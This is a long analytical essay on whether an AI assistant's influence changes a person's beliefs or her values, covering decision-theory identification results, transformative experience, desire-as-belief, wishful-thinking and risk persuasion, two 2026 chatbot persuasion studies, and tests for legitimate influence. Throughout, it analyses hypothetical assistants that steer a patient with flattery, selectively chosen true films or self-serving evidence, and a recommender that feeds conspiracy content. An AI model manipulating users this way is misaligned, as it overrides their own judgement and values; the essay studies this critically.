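Everything so far assumes that the person maximises expected utility. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They split behaviour into a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner can represent anything from perfect rationality to habit and error. An observer sees the behaviour but not the reward function or the planner.

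For any reward function, some planner (a rule for turning rewards into choices) would produce the choices a person made. For example, the person with the bad knee asks for exercise after the praise. She may now value exercise for itself and have chosen well, or her values may be unchanged and the flattery may have clouded her judgement. An assistant that believes the first explanation should arrange exercise, and one that believes the second should probably ask her again when the flattery has worn off.

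When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the behaviour itself. One is that she is perfectly rational and her only goal is to do exactly what she does. Another is that she is perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst option, and has the opposite goal. A third is that she wants nothing and acts by a fixed rule. Each needs only a description of her behaviour and a line or two more. The sensible explanation, that she wants a working knee and is susceptible to flattery, is probably more complicated, because it has to describe both her goals and her weaknesses.

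The result concerns an observer who relies only on behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. People interpret each other well enough because they also make assumptions about what humans want and what mistakes they make. An assistant needs such assumptions too, in the form of the bridging law described earlier.

### Assuming that a prize keeps its value

The oldest remedy for state-dependent utility is to assume that a prize is worth the same to the person in every state. Under that assumption, her bets on the states measure her beliefs. Savage conceded to Aumann that the problem was serious, but wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along."

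The assumption is reasonable for events she has no stake in. For her own knee, an assistant could at least choose a prize whose value depends little on whether the knee works. Hiking boots are worth more to someone with a working knee, but an audiobook subscription is probably worth about the same either way. The assistant could also offer bets with several kinds and sizes of prize. If the bets imply different odds, as the dollar and the yen did, the value of at least one prize depends on the state. If they imply the same odds, those odds could still be wrong, because she might enjoy everything less with a bad knee.

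### Asking about something she has no stake in

Tsakas proposes asking instead about a proxy, a second uncertain fact that is related to the main one but doesn't matter to her once she knows the main one. For example, the paralysed man may take part in a drug trial, with a 50 per cent chance of getting the new drug and a 50 per cent chance of getting a placebo. His wife cares a great deal whether he recovers, but once she knows whether he has, she doesn't care which he took.

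The method has three steps:

1. Ask her how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. An ordinary scoring rule works for each question, because she is paid for each answer only in the state it concerns, where money has a single value. Suppose she says 0.8 and 0.4.
2. Find the probability x of recovery that fits these answers to the known odds of the trial: 0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.5, so x = 0.25.
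3. Work out her belief without the drug. The chance that he takes the placebo and recovers is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the chance that he takes the placebo is 0.5, so she puts his recovery on the placebo at 0.1. This is what she believed before anyone mentioned the trial.

The method depends on three assumptions that her choices can't confirm. She must have no stake in the proxy once the main fact is settled, an assumption that would fail if the drug had unpleasant side effects. There must be some event, here the placebo, that leaves her original belief unchanged. And she must accept the stated odds. She must also believe that the proxy is related to the main fact, but her answers show whether she does. Tsakas compares the method to the use of instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers also replace an implausible assumption about one variable with a more plausible one about another.

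An assistant could usually construct a proxy. In Tsakas's method, it would ask several doctors whether the knee can heal and put a green ball in an urn for each yes and a red one for each no. It would then add some meaningless balls, half green and half red, and draw one. Suppose the ball is green. The assistant truthfully tells her that half the green balls are meaningless, then asks how likely it is that this one came from a doctor if her knee can heal, and how likely if it can't. She has little reason to care about the ball for its own sake, and if she assumes it is meaningless, her belief about her knee stays the same.

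The difficulty is that few people can judge these odds precisely enough. If she thinks the doctors are right three times in four and started with a belief of 0.5, her answers should be 60 and 33 per cent. If she started with 0.7, they should be about 56 and 29 per cent. An error of four percentage points in both answers therefore looks the same as the whole effect of the medical test. A proxy with a stronger link to the knee would leave more room for error.

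### Asking about situations she isn't in

The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler use hypothetical preferences. The person ranks outcomes that include the state, such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded", and lotteries over them with stated chances. Because the chances are stated, her own beliefs shouldn't affect her answers, so the answers can be used to work out her utility in each state. Her ordinary choices reflect her probabilities multiplied by her utilities, so dividing by those utilities recovers her beliefs.

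In the knee example, an assistant could ask what she would choose if she knew that the chance of healing was 0.5. With her original values she would choose surgery, because surgery is worth 6 and exercise 5. With the rescaled values she would choose exercise, which is then worth 7. Her answer would distinguish the two explanations, which no bet could do, provided that she really sets her own belief aside.

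That proviso matters because an observer could apply the same rescaling to her hypothetical answers. Questions that all state the same chance therefore can't settle her beliefs, and Karni and Schmeidler also need comparisons between lotteries with different chances. Nobody can choose between a world in which the operation has succeeded and one in which it has failed, so Baccelli calls these comparisons impossible choices. But he argues that when the person can't influence the event, any complete solution must go beyond choices in some way like this. Tsakas finds hypothetical methods cumbersome and uses only real bets, but his assumptions about the proxy also come from outside her choices.

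If she can influence the event, her efforts are a further clue, since someone who works hard to bring about a state presumably cares about it. But stakes can change what people try to do. In one of Baccelli's examples, an archer who has bet that he will miss has a reason to miss on purpose.

### Taking her word for it

The simplest remedy is to ask her how likely she thinks it is that her knee can heal. This avoids the identification problem because she states a probability, such as 0.5, directly instead of revealing it through a bet. Asking her assumes that she knows her own belief, reports it honestly, and acts on it.

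The last assumption can be partly checked, and *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests it on language models. If an agent acts on the belief it states, then whenever it states the same belief, the rest of the context should make no difference to its choices. The paper proves that this holds even for agents who weigh losses more heavily than gains or distort probabilities, provided that the context affects their evaluations only through their beliefs.

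Praise can make it unclear whether an assistant has changed people's beliefs or their values. Suppose two groups of patients both put the chance of healing at 0.5, but the group that the assistant praised chooses exercise more often. Either the praised patients aren't reporting the belief they act on, or the praise has changed what they value. Unless the designer trusts the patients' reports, the difference in choices isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

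Paying for accurate answers may make people more careful, but it can also distort their choices. If the assistant paid the patient for predicting how well her treatment would turn out, she would have a reason to choose surgery because she already knows its worth. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) studies questions that a researcher asks after someone makes a choice. If a question fails the paper's conditions, no payment scheme lets the researcher honestly tell people that they will earn the most by choosing as they would without the question and then answering truthfully.

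An assistant also has a record of what it told her before and after her bets changed, which an economist running an experiment often lacks. A good result on the 70/30 test should multiply the odds implied by her bets by 7/3, whatever the money is worth to her in each state, as long as that worth hasn't changed. If her odds have moved from even to 7 to 3 and the assistant has shown her no evidence, it should suspect that it has changed what she cares about. But something she read elsewhere could move her bets just as far, and the assistant's record might not include it.

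## When learning changes what a person values

An assistant's record of what it told someone is useful for judging whether it informed her or altered her terminal preferences if each thing it told her changed only her beliefs or only her values. Some ways of learning change both at once, and then even an observer who could read her mind might be unable to tell which the assistant had done.

### Learning what something is like

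Someone who has never tasted durian doesn't know what it is like or how much she would value it, even if friends tell her that the fruit smells like dead rats. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses this example to explain the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of transformative experience. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she couldn't have learned any other way, and personally transformative if it changes her core preferences. Falling in love for the first time, the main example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, is often both.

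Some assistance games model a person who is still learning what she likes. This works for tasting durian, where her tastes are fixed and she finds out what they are by trying it, but not for becoming a parent, which also changes the values she uses to judge the experience.

Paul argues that nobody can make such a choice by comparing expected utilities, because a person can't put a value on an outcome she can't imagine. One reply is that she can rely on other people's reports. If most people similar to her enjoyed durian, she probably will too. But reports about parenthood come from people it has already changed. Even if nine in ten parents are glad they had children, a woman who cares most about her research can't use that fact alone to decide whether to become someone who cares about it less.

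*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) applies Paul's argument to advice from AI systems. A system may predict someone's health or chance of getting a university place, but the prediction can't settle what it will mean to become the person who lives that future. A precise forecast can mislead by making the decision look like an ordinary one with a few facts missing.

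The same problem can arise in the knee example. Suppose the assistant talks the person into six weeks of exercise, which give her no evidence about whether her knee can heal. By the end she enjoys the exercise, which adds 2 to its value. If the trial revealed a liking she already had, exercise was better than surgery by 1 from the start. If the trial created the liking, exercise is worse by 1 under her original preferences. She can't go back and check, and she may be unable to say which happened, because acquiring a taste can feel just like discovering one. The same doubt applies to the person who came to love strawberries.

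Randell (2023), in *Familiar transformative experiences*, argues that a familiar kind of experience can also transform someone if her perspective has changed. So an assistant can't avoid the problem by being careful only about experiences that are new to the person.

### Facts that change feelings

Some philosophers, including Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, define what is good for a person in terms of what she would want if she were fully and vividly informed. This seems to give an assistant a clear goal, which is to inform her as well as it can and then trust her preferences.

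But vivid information can change feelings as well as beliefs. Suppose the person with the bad knee has already read what surgery involves and knows the odds. The assistant shows her a film of the operation. The film is accurate and doesn't change her estimate of the odds, but it disgusts her, and surgery is now worth 4 to her instead of 6. She asks for exercise, which is still worth 5 on average. If she had instead seen a film about patients whose exercise failed, the worth of failed exercise to her might have dropped from 0 to −4. Exercise would then average 3, and she would stay with surgery, still worth 6. If she saw both films, she would choose surgery by 4 to 3.

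An assistant that wanted her to exercise could therefore show her only the first film without telling her anything false. Brandt would presumably answer that she should see everything relevant, repeatedly, and that the desires that survive are the rational ones. This would stop the assistant from influencing her by choosing which film to show, but it doesn't show that the feelings the films produce are always a better guide than the ones she had before. A nurse who pictured infected wounds at every meal might stop wanting to eat, but that wouldn't make her earlier appetite a mistake.

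Railton's version avoids part of this difficulty. It asks what a fully informed version of the nurse would want her actual self to want, and that adviser could tell her to enjoy her dinner. But the adviser needs values of her own, and full information may have changed those too. Connie Rosati and David Sobel raised the related objection that being fully informed about possible lives requires knowing what it is like to live each of them. Someone who had lived as both a nun and a soldier might judge both lives very differently from anyone who had lived only one, and it isn't clear why her judgement should settle what is good for a woman who has lived neither.

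### Arguments about what is good

A moral argument may contain no new facts about the world. Suppose such an argument convinces a woman that killing animals for food is wrong, and she comes to want her town to close its slaughterhouse. The argument informed her if her values are beliefs about what is good, but altered her terminal preferences if they aren't beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis tried to refute one precise version of the view that values are beliefs about what is good.

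Lewis attacked a version called the desire-as-belief thesis, which holds that a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Let A be the proposition that the town closes the slaughterhouse, and Å the proposition that closing it would be good. Let P be her degree of belief and V her degree of desire, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lewis's simplest argument has four steps.

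1. By the thesis, V(A) = P(Å).
2. Learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. This premise is called Invariance.
3. The thesis must still hold after she learns A. Her desire for A is then P(Å given A), and by Invariance it equals her earlier desire, so P(Å) = P(Å given A).
4. Ordinary learning can break this equality, so a rational person can't always satisfy the thesis.

For the last step, suppose she thinks A and Å are independent and each have a chance of 0.5. The four combinations of true and false then each have a chance of 0.25, and the equality holds. A reliable friend now tells her that at least one is true, which leaves three combinations, each with a chance of 1/3. Å is true in two of the three, so P(Å) is 2/3. But A is true in two of them, and Å is true in only one of those, so P(Å given A) is still 1/2.

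Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson reply in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) that Invariance is false. Lewis was working in Jeffrey's framework, where the value of a proposition is something like how welcome the news of its truth would be. The proposition "the town closes the slaughterhouse or it doesn't" is never news, so its value stays fixed. That value is also an average:

V(A) · P(A) + V(not A) · P(not A).

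As she becomes certain of A, the second term vanishes, so V(A) must approach the fixed value. Someone who is sure she will survive the day isn't excited to hear that she will. For example, set the fixed value at 0, as Jeffrey does, and suppose that closing is better than not closing by 10. (Lewis's scale from 0 to 1 doesn't matter here.)

| Chance that the town closes it | Value of the news that it closes | Value of the news that it doesn't | Difference |
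|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | −5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | −9.9 | 10 |

The same table applies to an assistant that measures how much she cares about the closure by what she would give up to bring it about. That measure would fall as she came to expect the closure anyway, even though her ranking of the two outcomes never changed.

Lewis defended Invariance by considering cases described so fully that they include the truth about what is good. He wrote that if pain were the only good and everyone were about to suffer forever, he would have to call that case good, whatever he actually thinks of pain. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that this argument requires propositions that assess their own goodness. A believer in desire-as-belief can avoid such propositions by allowing propositions about the goodness of ordinary facts but none about the goodness of goodness.

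The thesis has another problem, which doesn't depend on Invariance. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard and are in equal danger. A person is almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and she thinks saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving one. By the thesis, her degree of belief that saving both would be good must then be nearly 2, but a degree of belief can't exceed 1. The simple thesis fails because it treats goodness as all or nothing.

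Bradley and Stefánsson therefore prefer a version due to the philosopher John Broome, in which she desires A as much as she expects the world to be good if A is true:

V(A) = Σ i · P(Gᵢ given A), summed over the degrees of goodness i.

Here Gᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree i. This version follows from Jeffrey's formula, but it seems to bring Invariance back, because learning A doesn't change any probability already conditional on A. Their solution is that some worlds move from one degree of goodness to another when her desires change, so Gᵢ doesn't always cover the same possible worlds.

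Lewis's argument therefore doesn't rule out treating a moral argument as information, but the repaired thesis doesn't show that it is information. According to Broome, people can accept his formula whether or not they think desires determine what is good. They disagree about why the closure of a slaughterhouse has a higher degree of goodness after the argument. The equation is the same whether the reason is a truth she has grasped, in which case the person who argued with her informed her, or her own new attitude, in which case that person changed her values.

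### When a concept changes

A person may also value something under a description that later turns out not to fit the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) illustrates this with an artificial agent that cares about temperature. When the agent learns that temperature is the movement of atoms, it comes to care about how atoms move. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't fundamental or clearly defined, and its goal may no longer refer to anything in its picture of the world. According to *What's a good ontology?* (2015), the 2011 paper's approach is that if the picture changes only slightly, the old goal should translate nearly one-to-one into the new terms.

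A translation is harder to find when the old concept never settled the new cases. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes two hypothetical people with almost the same moral values, both opposed to coercion. Both come to think of a mind as made up of parts that can put pressure on one another, for instance through guilt. Their old concept of coercion doesn't settle whether it counts as coercion when a person's conscience forces the rest of her to behave. Although they accept the same improved theory, they come to value different things. One decides that only coercing other people matters, while the other decides that coercion within a mind is also bad and lets her conscience push her around less.

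An assistant that taught them the theory would have told them both something true. Neither had a hidden opinion about inner coercion for the theory to uncover, so we can't say it merely helped them apply their old values. The theory also didn't push either of them towards a particular answer.

Losing a religious faith raises the same question on a larger scale. Suppose a woman asks her assistant about the history of her scriptures, gets honest answers and stops believing in God. On one view her terminal preferences haven't changed, because she still values what God would want and has learned only that there is no God. But if she thought that God made everything else good, she has to find a new basis for valuing her family and her work, and her old values may not tell her which to choose. The correction test classes her religious commitment as instrumental, because it disappeared when she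 lost a belief, but she would never have described it as a means to anything.

### Wanting something to be true

Influence also runs from wants to beliefs. Augias and Barreto (2022), in *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, model a listener who enjoys expecting good outcomes. After seeing the evidence, she gives up some accuracy for a more pleasant expectation, and the further her belief is from the one Bayes' rule recommends, the greater the psychological cost to her. If μ(s) is the correct probability of state s, and she chooses act a, her belief in s is proportional to

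μ(s) · exp(ρ · u(a, s)),

where u(a, s) is what the act is worth to her in that state and ρ measures how wishful she is. She becomes too optimistic about whatever would make her chosen act turn out well. If the act is worth the same in every state, as surgery is in the knee example, she has nothing to gain and her belief stays accurate.

In the knee example, let ρ be 0.05. With her original preferences, she still chooses surgery and puts her chance of healing at 0.5. The assistant then praises her, which adds 2 to the value she places on exercise. She asks for exercise, and her belief that her knee can heal rises to 0.62, although she has seen no evidence. The assistant changed her terminal preferences, which in turn changed her belief. A designer who asked her how likely her knee was to heal would get a higher answer than before, and might conclude that the assistant had given her information.

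Wishful thinking also makes persuasion easier when the sender recommends the exciting option. An assistant that gains from exercise, and doesn't praise her, must bring an accurate listener's belief to 0.6. At ρ = 0.05, evidence that justifies a belief of 0.54 is enough, because wishful thinking raises her belief to 0.66. Her average payoff under the test that is best for the assistant falls from 6 to 5.44.

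Cautious advice, by contrast, is less persuasive to a wishful person. In one of Augias and Barreto's examples, a person decides whether to take a preventive treatment for a disease. The risk of infection is either 10 or 90 per cent, and the treatment prevents four infections in five. At the costs Augias and Barreto choose, an accurate person takes the treatment once she thinks the chance of the higher risk is at least 27 per cent. A fairly wishful person takes it only if the evidence would lead an accurate person to put that chance at 69 per cent or more. They suggest this as one reason why information campaigns often fail to get people to invest in prevention.

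An observer can't tell from her choices whether she is a wishful thinker. Augias and Barreto prove that a wishful thinker acts exactly like a person with accurate beliefs and payoffs exp(ρ · u), who is fonder of risk. This is another case where different combinations of beliefs and values produce the same behaviour.

### Risk attitudes that depend on earlier beliefs

In *Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion*, Liu models a listener whose attitude to risk depends on what she believed before she learned the facts. As in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender can only choose a signal. The listener later observes the state of the world and then revises her attitude to risk.

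The person judges a gamble by the average of its worst outcomes, for example the worst two thirds. Liu requires her revisions to be time-consistent, which means that her judgements in the separate states must combine into the judgement she made before she knew the state. His example has two equally likely states. She loses 52 or 28 in the steady state and 60 or 0 in the variable state, with even chances. Her worst two thirds across both states contain every loss of 60 and 52, and two thirds of the losses of 28. This group includes five sixths of the outcomes in the steady state, so if she learns that the state is steady, she averages its worst five sixths and gets 42.4. It includes only the losses of 60 from the variable state, so if she learns that the state is variable, she averages its worst half and gets 60.

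A different earlier belief changes which losses are among her worst two thirds, and so changes her attitude after she learns the state.

| Her earlier chance of the steady state | Outcomes she counts if it is steady | Her perceived loss | Outcomes she counts if it is variable | Her perceived loss | Average perceived loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | all | 40 | worst two thirds | 45 | 45 |
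| 1/3 | all | 40 | worst half | 60 | 53.3 |
| 1/2 | worst five sixths | 42.4 | worst half | 60 | 51.2 |
| Close to 1 | worst two thirds | 46 | worst half | 60 | 46 |

A sender who wants her to feel safe can lower the average perceived loss from 51.2 to about 45.5 with a signal that almost reveals the state. A sender who wants her to worry can raise it only to about 51.5. The signal that does this leaves her belief at one third in three out of four cases and otherwise makes her almost sure of the steady state. Liu suggests that someone trying to get her to protect a computer system would want her to worry, while an attacker would want her to feel safe.

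His general theorem shows that a sender can lower her average perceived risk if there is some belief she would gladly give the receiver, and the gain from it outweighs the losses from the other beliefs that the same signal has to produce. In an application to reinsurance, which is insurance bought by insurers, the insurer buys cover in a given state only if she is cautious enough in that state. If the insurer would already buy in both states, the reinsurer gains nothing from persuasion. Otherwise, the right signal can get the insurer to buy more often.

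In Liu's model, earlier messages still affect a listener's choices after she knows the state, unlike in persuasion with fixed utility. Suppose two listeners started with the same rule for judging risk and both now know that the state is steady. Someone unexpectedly offers to take over the loss for a payment of 41. The listener who had thought the states equally likely accepts, because the loss feels like 42.4 to her. The listener whose belief a message had moved to one third refuses, because the loss feels like 40 to her.

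Whether the sender altered the second listener's terminal preferences depends on which preference one looks at. Her rule for judging the whole gamble hasn't changed. Her later attitude follows from that rule and her belief, so it is derived in Strohmaier and Messerli's terms. But she now knows which state she is in, and one could ask why losses that can no longer happen should affect her judgement. The argument from time consistency is that otherwise she might abandon plans she had good reason to make. Liu cites evidence that people's attitudes to risk are unstable, but he doesn't test whether they change in this way.

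### Two experiments with chatbots

Two studies from 2026 measured whether short conversations with AI systems changed people's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and the other four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Participants rated the acts again straight afterwards, and 47 of them did so once more 14 to 16 days later.

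| What the chatbot did | People | First rating | Straight afterwards | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Kept to other topics | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The changes towards strictness were large, with a Cohen's d (a difference measured in standard deviations) of 1.58 at first. For the follow-up, the abstract gives 2.07 and the results section gives 2.27. The changes towards leniency had a d between 0.83 and 1.05. When the researchers combined both directions into one index and compared it with the neutral chats, the evidence at two weeks was weaker (d = 0.41, p = 0.043).

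The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate something twice. The neutral chats are a poor check on this drift because they covered acts with both high and low ratings, so drifts in opposite directions would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. Participants rated both chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that they didn't notice the influence. Asking them would have been a more direct test.

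The rating doesn't show whether a participant's beliefs or values changed. Because the manager is described in only one sentence, a participant might become more lenient because she now believes something different about the case, such as that the relative had no other way to earn a living. Her standards might also have changed, so that she now thinks favouritism matters less. Asking what she assumed about the manager would help distinguish these explanations, as would having her rate a case of favouritism she hadn't discussed, since a new standard should carry over to it. Participants' ratings of how severely the offender should be punished changed little and inconsistently. That could mean that their standards hadn't moved much, but the researchers point out that the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality and that people judge punishment by a partly separate process.

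*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) is a preregistered study of 200 adults in the United States. Participants gave written advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better job in another city when his partner wants to stay. Before advising on the second, they either talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes or read a fixed text written by AI, with 50 people in each of the four conditions. The researchers instructed the systems to help people think, without recommending a decision or advocating any values. After each dilemma, participants read short descriptions of people and rated from 1 to 6 how similar each person was to them. The researchers used these ratings to calculate how much weight each participant gave to personal goals, such as achievement and independence, relative to social ones, such as tradition and care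 for others.

Compared with the fixed text, all three systems moved people towards personal goals immediately after the conversation. The shift was 0.43 points for ChatGPT (d = 0.51), 0.38 for Claude (d = 0.46) and 0.31 for Gemini (d = 0.37). Most of the shift came from a greater emphasis on success and status, and people's concern for others barely fell in absolute terms. After the next dilemma, which participants handled without AI, the differences were between −0.06 and 0.08 points and no longer significant. The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the text, so extra thinking time may explain part of the shift.

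This questionnaire comes closer to measuring values than a verdict on one manager does, because it has no questions about the facts of a case. But a participant who says that an ambitious person is "like me" is reporting a belief about herself, and a conversation about careers might have changed that belief rather than what she cares about. The shift faded within minutes, which counts against both a new belief about herself and a new terminal preference, since people don't usually lose either that quickly. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the conversations changed which values were active while people were judging, but not the lasting order of their values. That fits Dietrich and List's account of how a shift of attention can change a choice. The change in moral ratings lasted at least two weeks, so attention alone is a less likely explanation for it, but a new belief about the case or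 a new standard could last that long.

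## Tests for legitimate influence

An observer who can't tell whether an assistant changed a person's beliefs or her values needs another way to judge the influence. Forbidding every deliberate change of values would go too far. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that many institutions try to shape what people want. Schools try to teach fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns try to reduce people's desire to smoke. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several tests for when an influence is legitimate, meaning roughly that the person has no good grounds to complain about how it came about.

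### Truer beliefs and sound reasoning

Under the simplest test, an influence is legitimate if it leaves the person with truer beliefs. Correcting her mistakes helps her make better choices by the values she already has. Giving her an accurate medical result passes this test, while giving her a faked one or persuading her of a false conspiracy theory fails.

But beliefs can become more accurate without becoming more useful. In the knee example, we can score the person's belief by the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 if her knee can heal and 0 if it can't, so lower scores are better. Her initial belief of 0.5 scores 0.25. The 70/30 test lowers the average score to 0.21, and the persuasive test, which a self-interested assistant designed to get her to ask for exercise as often as possible, lowers it to 0.20. The persuasive test makes her beliefs more accurate than the 70/30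 test does, yet it leaves her expected payoff at 6, while the 70/30 test raises it to 6.5. Most of the persuasive test's gain in accuracy comes from the one case in six where she learns for certain that her knee can't heal, and she would have chosen surgery without any test.

A defender can answer that the assistant should also have told her whatever else it could easily find out. By that standard the persuasive test fails, because a conclusive test would have been worth 8 to her. That seems right, but the verdict depends on what the assistant held back as well as on what she believes. The weeks of praise raise a different problem, because they didn't change her beliefs about her knee. If an influence has to make her beliefs truer, praise fails, but so does a song that makes her fonder of the sea. Praise passes if the influence only has to avoid making her beliefs less true.

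Many philosophers instead call an influence legitimate if it works through the person's reasoning and manipulative if it bypasses that reasoning, because someone who receives reasons can weigh and reject them. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as a means of getting a person to do something she wasn't initially inclined to do. A sound test result can do that too, so something else must distinguish manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics that Irving could use to get Tonya to do one thing rather than another. He could nag her, make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his, or threaten to sulk. He could also draw her attention to something she fears about the other option and heighten that fear. The film that put the person with the bad knee off surgery did the same, although everything in it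 was true.

Bypassing reason can't fully explain manipulation, because some manipulators need their targets to reason well. Suppose a candidate with no religious convictions fills his speeches with biblical phrases so that religious voters will conclude that he shares their values. Their inference is sensible, and his plan fails if they don't make it. The persuasive test also works only if the patient understands the odds.

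*Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a more influential account, from Noggle's earlier work, that treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. The manipulator tries to make another person violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms for belief, desire or emotion. On this account, the candidate manipulates voters because he tries to give them a belief he knows to be false, and Irving manipulates Tonya if he tries to make her feel guilty when he thinks she has no reason to. According to the paper, this account survives counterexamples that defeat accounts based on hidden influence, subverted autonomy or bypassed reason, but it also fails.

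This account is difficult to apply to AI systems. Whether an act is trickery depends on what the manipulator thinks, and a recommender system trained on clicks may have no opinion about what its users ought to believe. On this account, it could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist without manipulating him. Asking directly whether the person's new belief, desire or feeling is appropriate would avoid this problem, but someone would then have to decide how much a person with a bad knee should fear an operation or enjoy exercise, which is itself a value judgement.

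### Asking the person before or after

Other tests leave that judgement to the person. One is whether she would have agreed to the influence beforehand, given an accurate description of it. The reason to go by her earlier values is that the influence hasn't affected them yet. The person with the bad knee would have agreed to the medical test but refused the praise, because the praise moves her to an option that is worse by 1 under her original preferences.

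Her earlier values might not settle the question, though. A post on Cardiff University's blog points out that someone whose choice will change her values, such as a prospective parent, could go by the values she has now, those she will have when she feels the effects, or something else.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. If prior agreement is the test, the assistant should refuse. Refusing may be what she needs, or it may hold her to a rule she now has good reason to drop. Earlier values can also result from bad influences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that people adapt their preferences to what is available, including in oppressive or addictive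 surroundings. A woman who has learned to expect no say in family decisions might refuse in advance to let anyone persuade her that she deserves one.

The test is easier to defend if it concerns the method of influence rather than the result. Someone can agree to try unfamiliar food, or to spend three years at university, without agreeing in advance to the tastes and opinions they end up with.

One could instead ask whether she endorses the change afterwards, when she has lived with the result and knows more about it. But an influence can itself produce the approval, as heroin and conspiracy content do. Even ordinary choices can have this effect. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people valued an option more after choosing it, most often when their preferences had been weak or uncertain. An unsure patient might therefore come to endorse whichever treatment the assistant steered her towards,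 whether exercise or surgery. Asking her after a drug or flattery has worn off helps with temporary effects, but not with a lasting change of values.

Unambiguous desirability protects both selves by requiring every version of the person to agree, so one dissenting self can veto a change that most people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues suggest refining this by letting a person's reward function evaluate the change from one reward function to another. Someone who dislikes strawberries but would like to enjoy them could then approve of tasting some. This helps only if people have opinions about how they want to change. Often they have none until somebody raises the possibility, and how the question is put may shape their answer.

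### Disclosure and consent

Much manipulation depends on secrecy, so another test is whether the person would still accept the influence after learning how and why the assistant used it. She would presumably accept the influence of a sound medical test, but she might not accept that of praise if she learned that the assistant had given it to change her mind.

Manipulation doesn't require secrecy, however. Nagging is done openly, and a prosecutor can design an investigation to get convictions while the judge knows exactly what he is doing. The result of a test can also depend on whether it concerns the effect of the influence or the method. Someone who became addicted after a forced dose of heroin still craves it when she knows how the craving arose, but she may condemn the person who forced it on her. The patient who takes the persuasive test knows its design and still chooses exercise, but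 she would have a fair complaint if she then learned that the assistant gains from exercise and could have arranged a conclusive test. Asking whether the person accepts the method is therefore the better test, but it still relies on the judgement of someone the influence may have changed. Bob, for example, would probably thank the system once he had become a conspiracy theorist.

Consent requires that the person actually agree, not just that she would have agreed. People pay therapists and teachers to change them, and an adult who wants this could reasonably resent an assistant that refused. But she may not know what she is agreeing to, especially if the experience will transform her, and the request for consent can itself influence her answer. Kanwal and Tran recall experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment more when the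 description gave survival rates than when it gave death rates, although the probabilities were the same. An assistant could likewise choose the wording most likely to get her consent.

Patients also consent to operations they have never had. Doctors generally consider this consent sufficient if the patient has the relevant facts, presented fairly, and can change her mind while it is still possible to stop. An assistant could meet this standard for a planned course of persuasion, but not for every remark that might shift someone's tastes.

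### Six cases

The table applies the seven tests to six cases. The patient knows how both medical tests work, and the persuasive one is the example of selectively designed evidence. In another case, the assistant truthfully tells someone who dislikes strawberries that she would come to love them, and she agrees to taste some. In another, someone forces a first dose of heroin on another person. In another, a recommender system shows Bob false conspiracy theories that he didn't ask for.

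| | Sound test | Persuasive test | Praise for exercise | Strawberries | Forced heroin | Conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truer beliefs | yes | yes | no change | slightly | slightly | no |
| Works through reasoning | yes | yes | no | partly | no | partly |
| Would have agreed beforehand | yes | indifferent | no | not at first | no | no |
| Endorses it afterwards | yes | usually | yes | yes | often | yes |
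| Every version agrees | yes | yes, barely | no | no | no | no |
| Accepts how and why it was done | yes | probably not | unclear | yes | probably not | unclear |
| Consented | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |

Only the sound medical test meets every criterion for legitimate influence. In the last four cases, the influence changed the person's preferences, so her later self tends to approve of it. Requiring every version of her to agree rules out all four. The results conflict because the criteria rely on the judgment of different versions of her.

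The legitimacy tests disagree about the persuasive test for another reason. Most of them compare an influence with doing nothing, and on average the persuasive test leaves the patient no worse off than doing nothing would. The complaint against the assistant is that it could have told her much more without any drawback. A legitimacy test that leaves out the comparison with telling her more will count a persuader's influence as legitimate even if the persuader reveals only what suits it.

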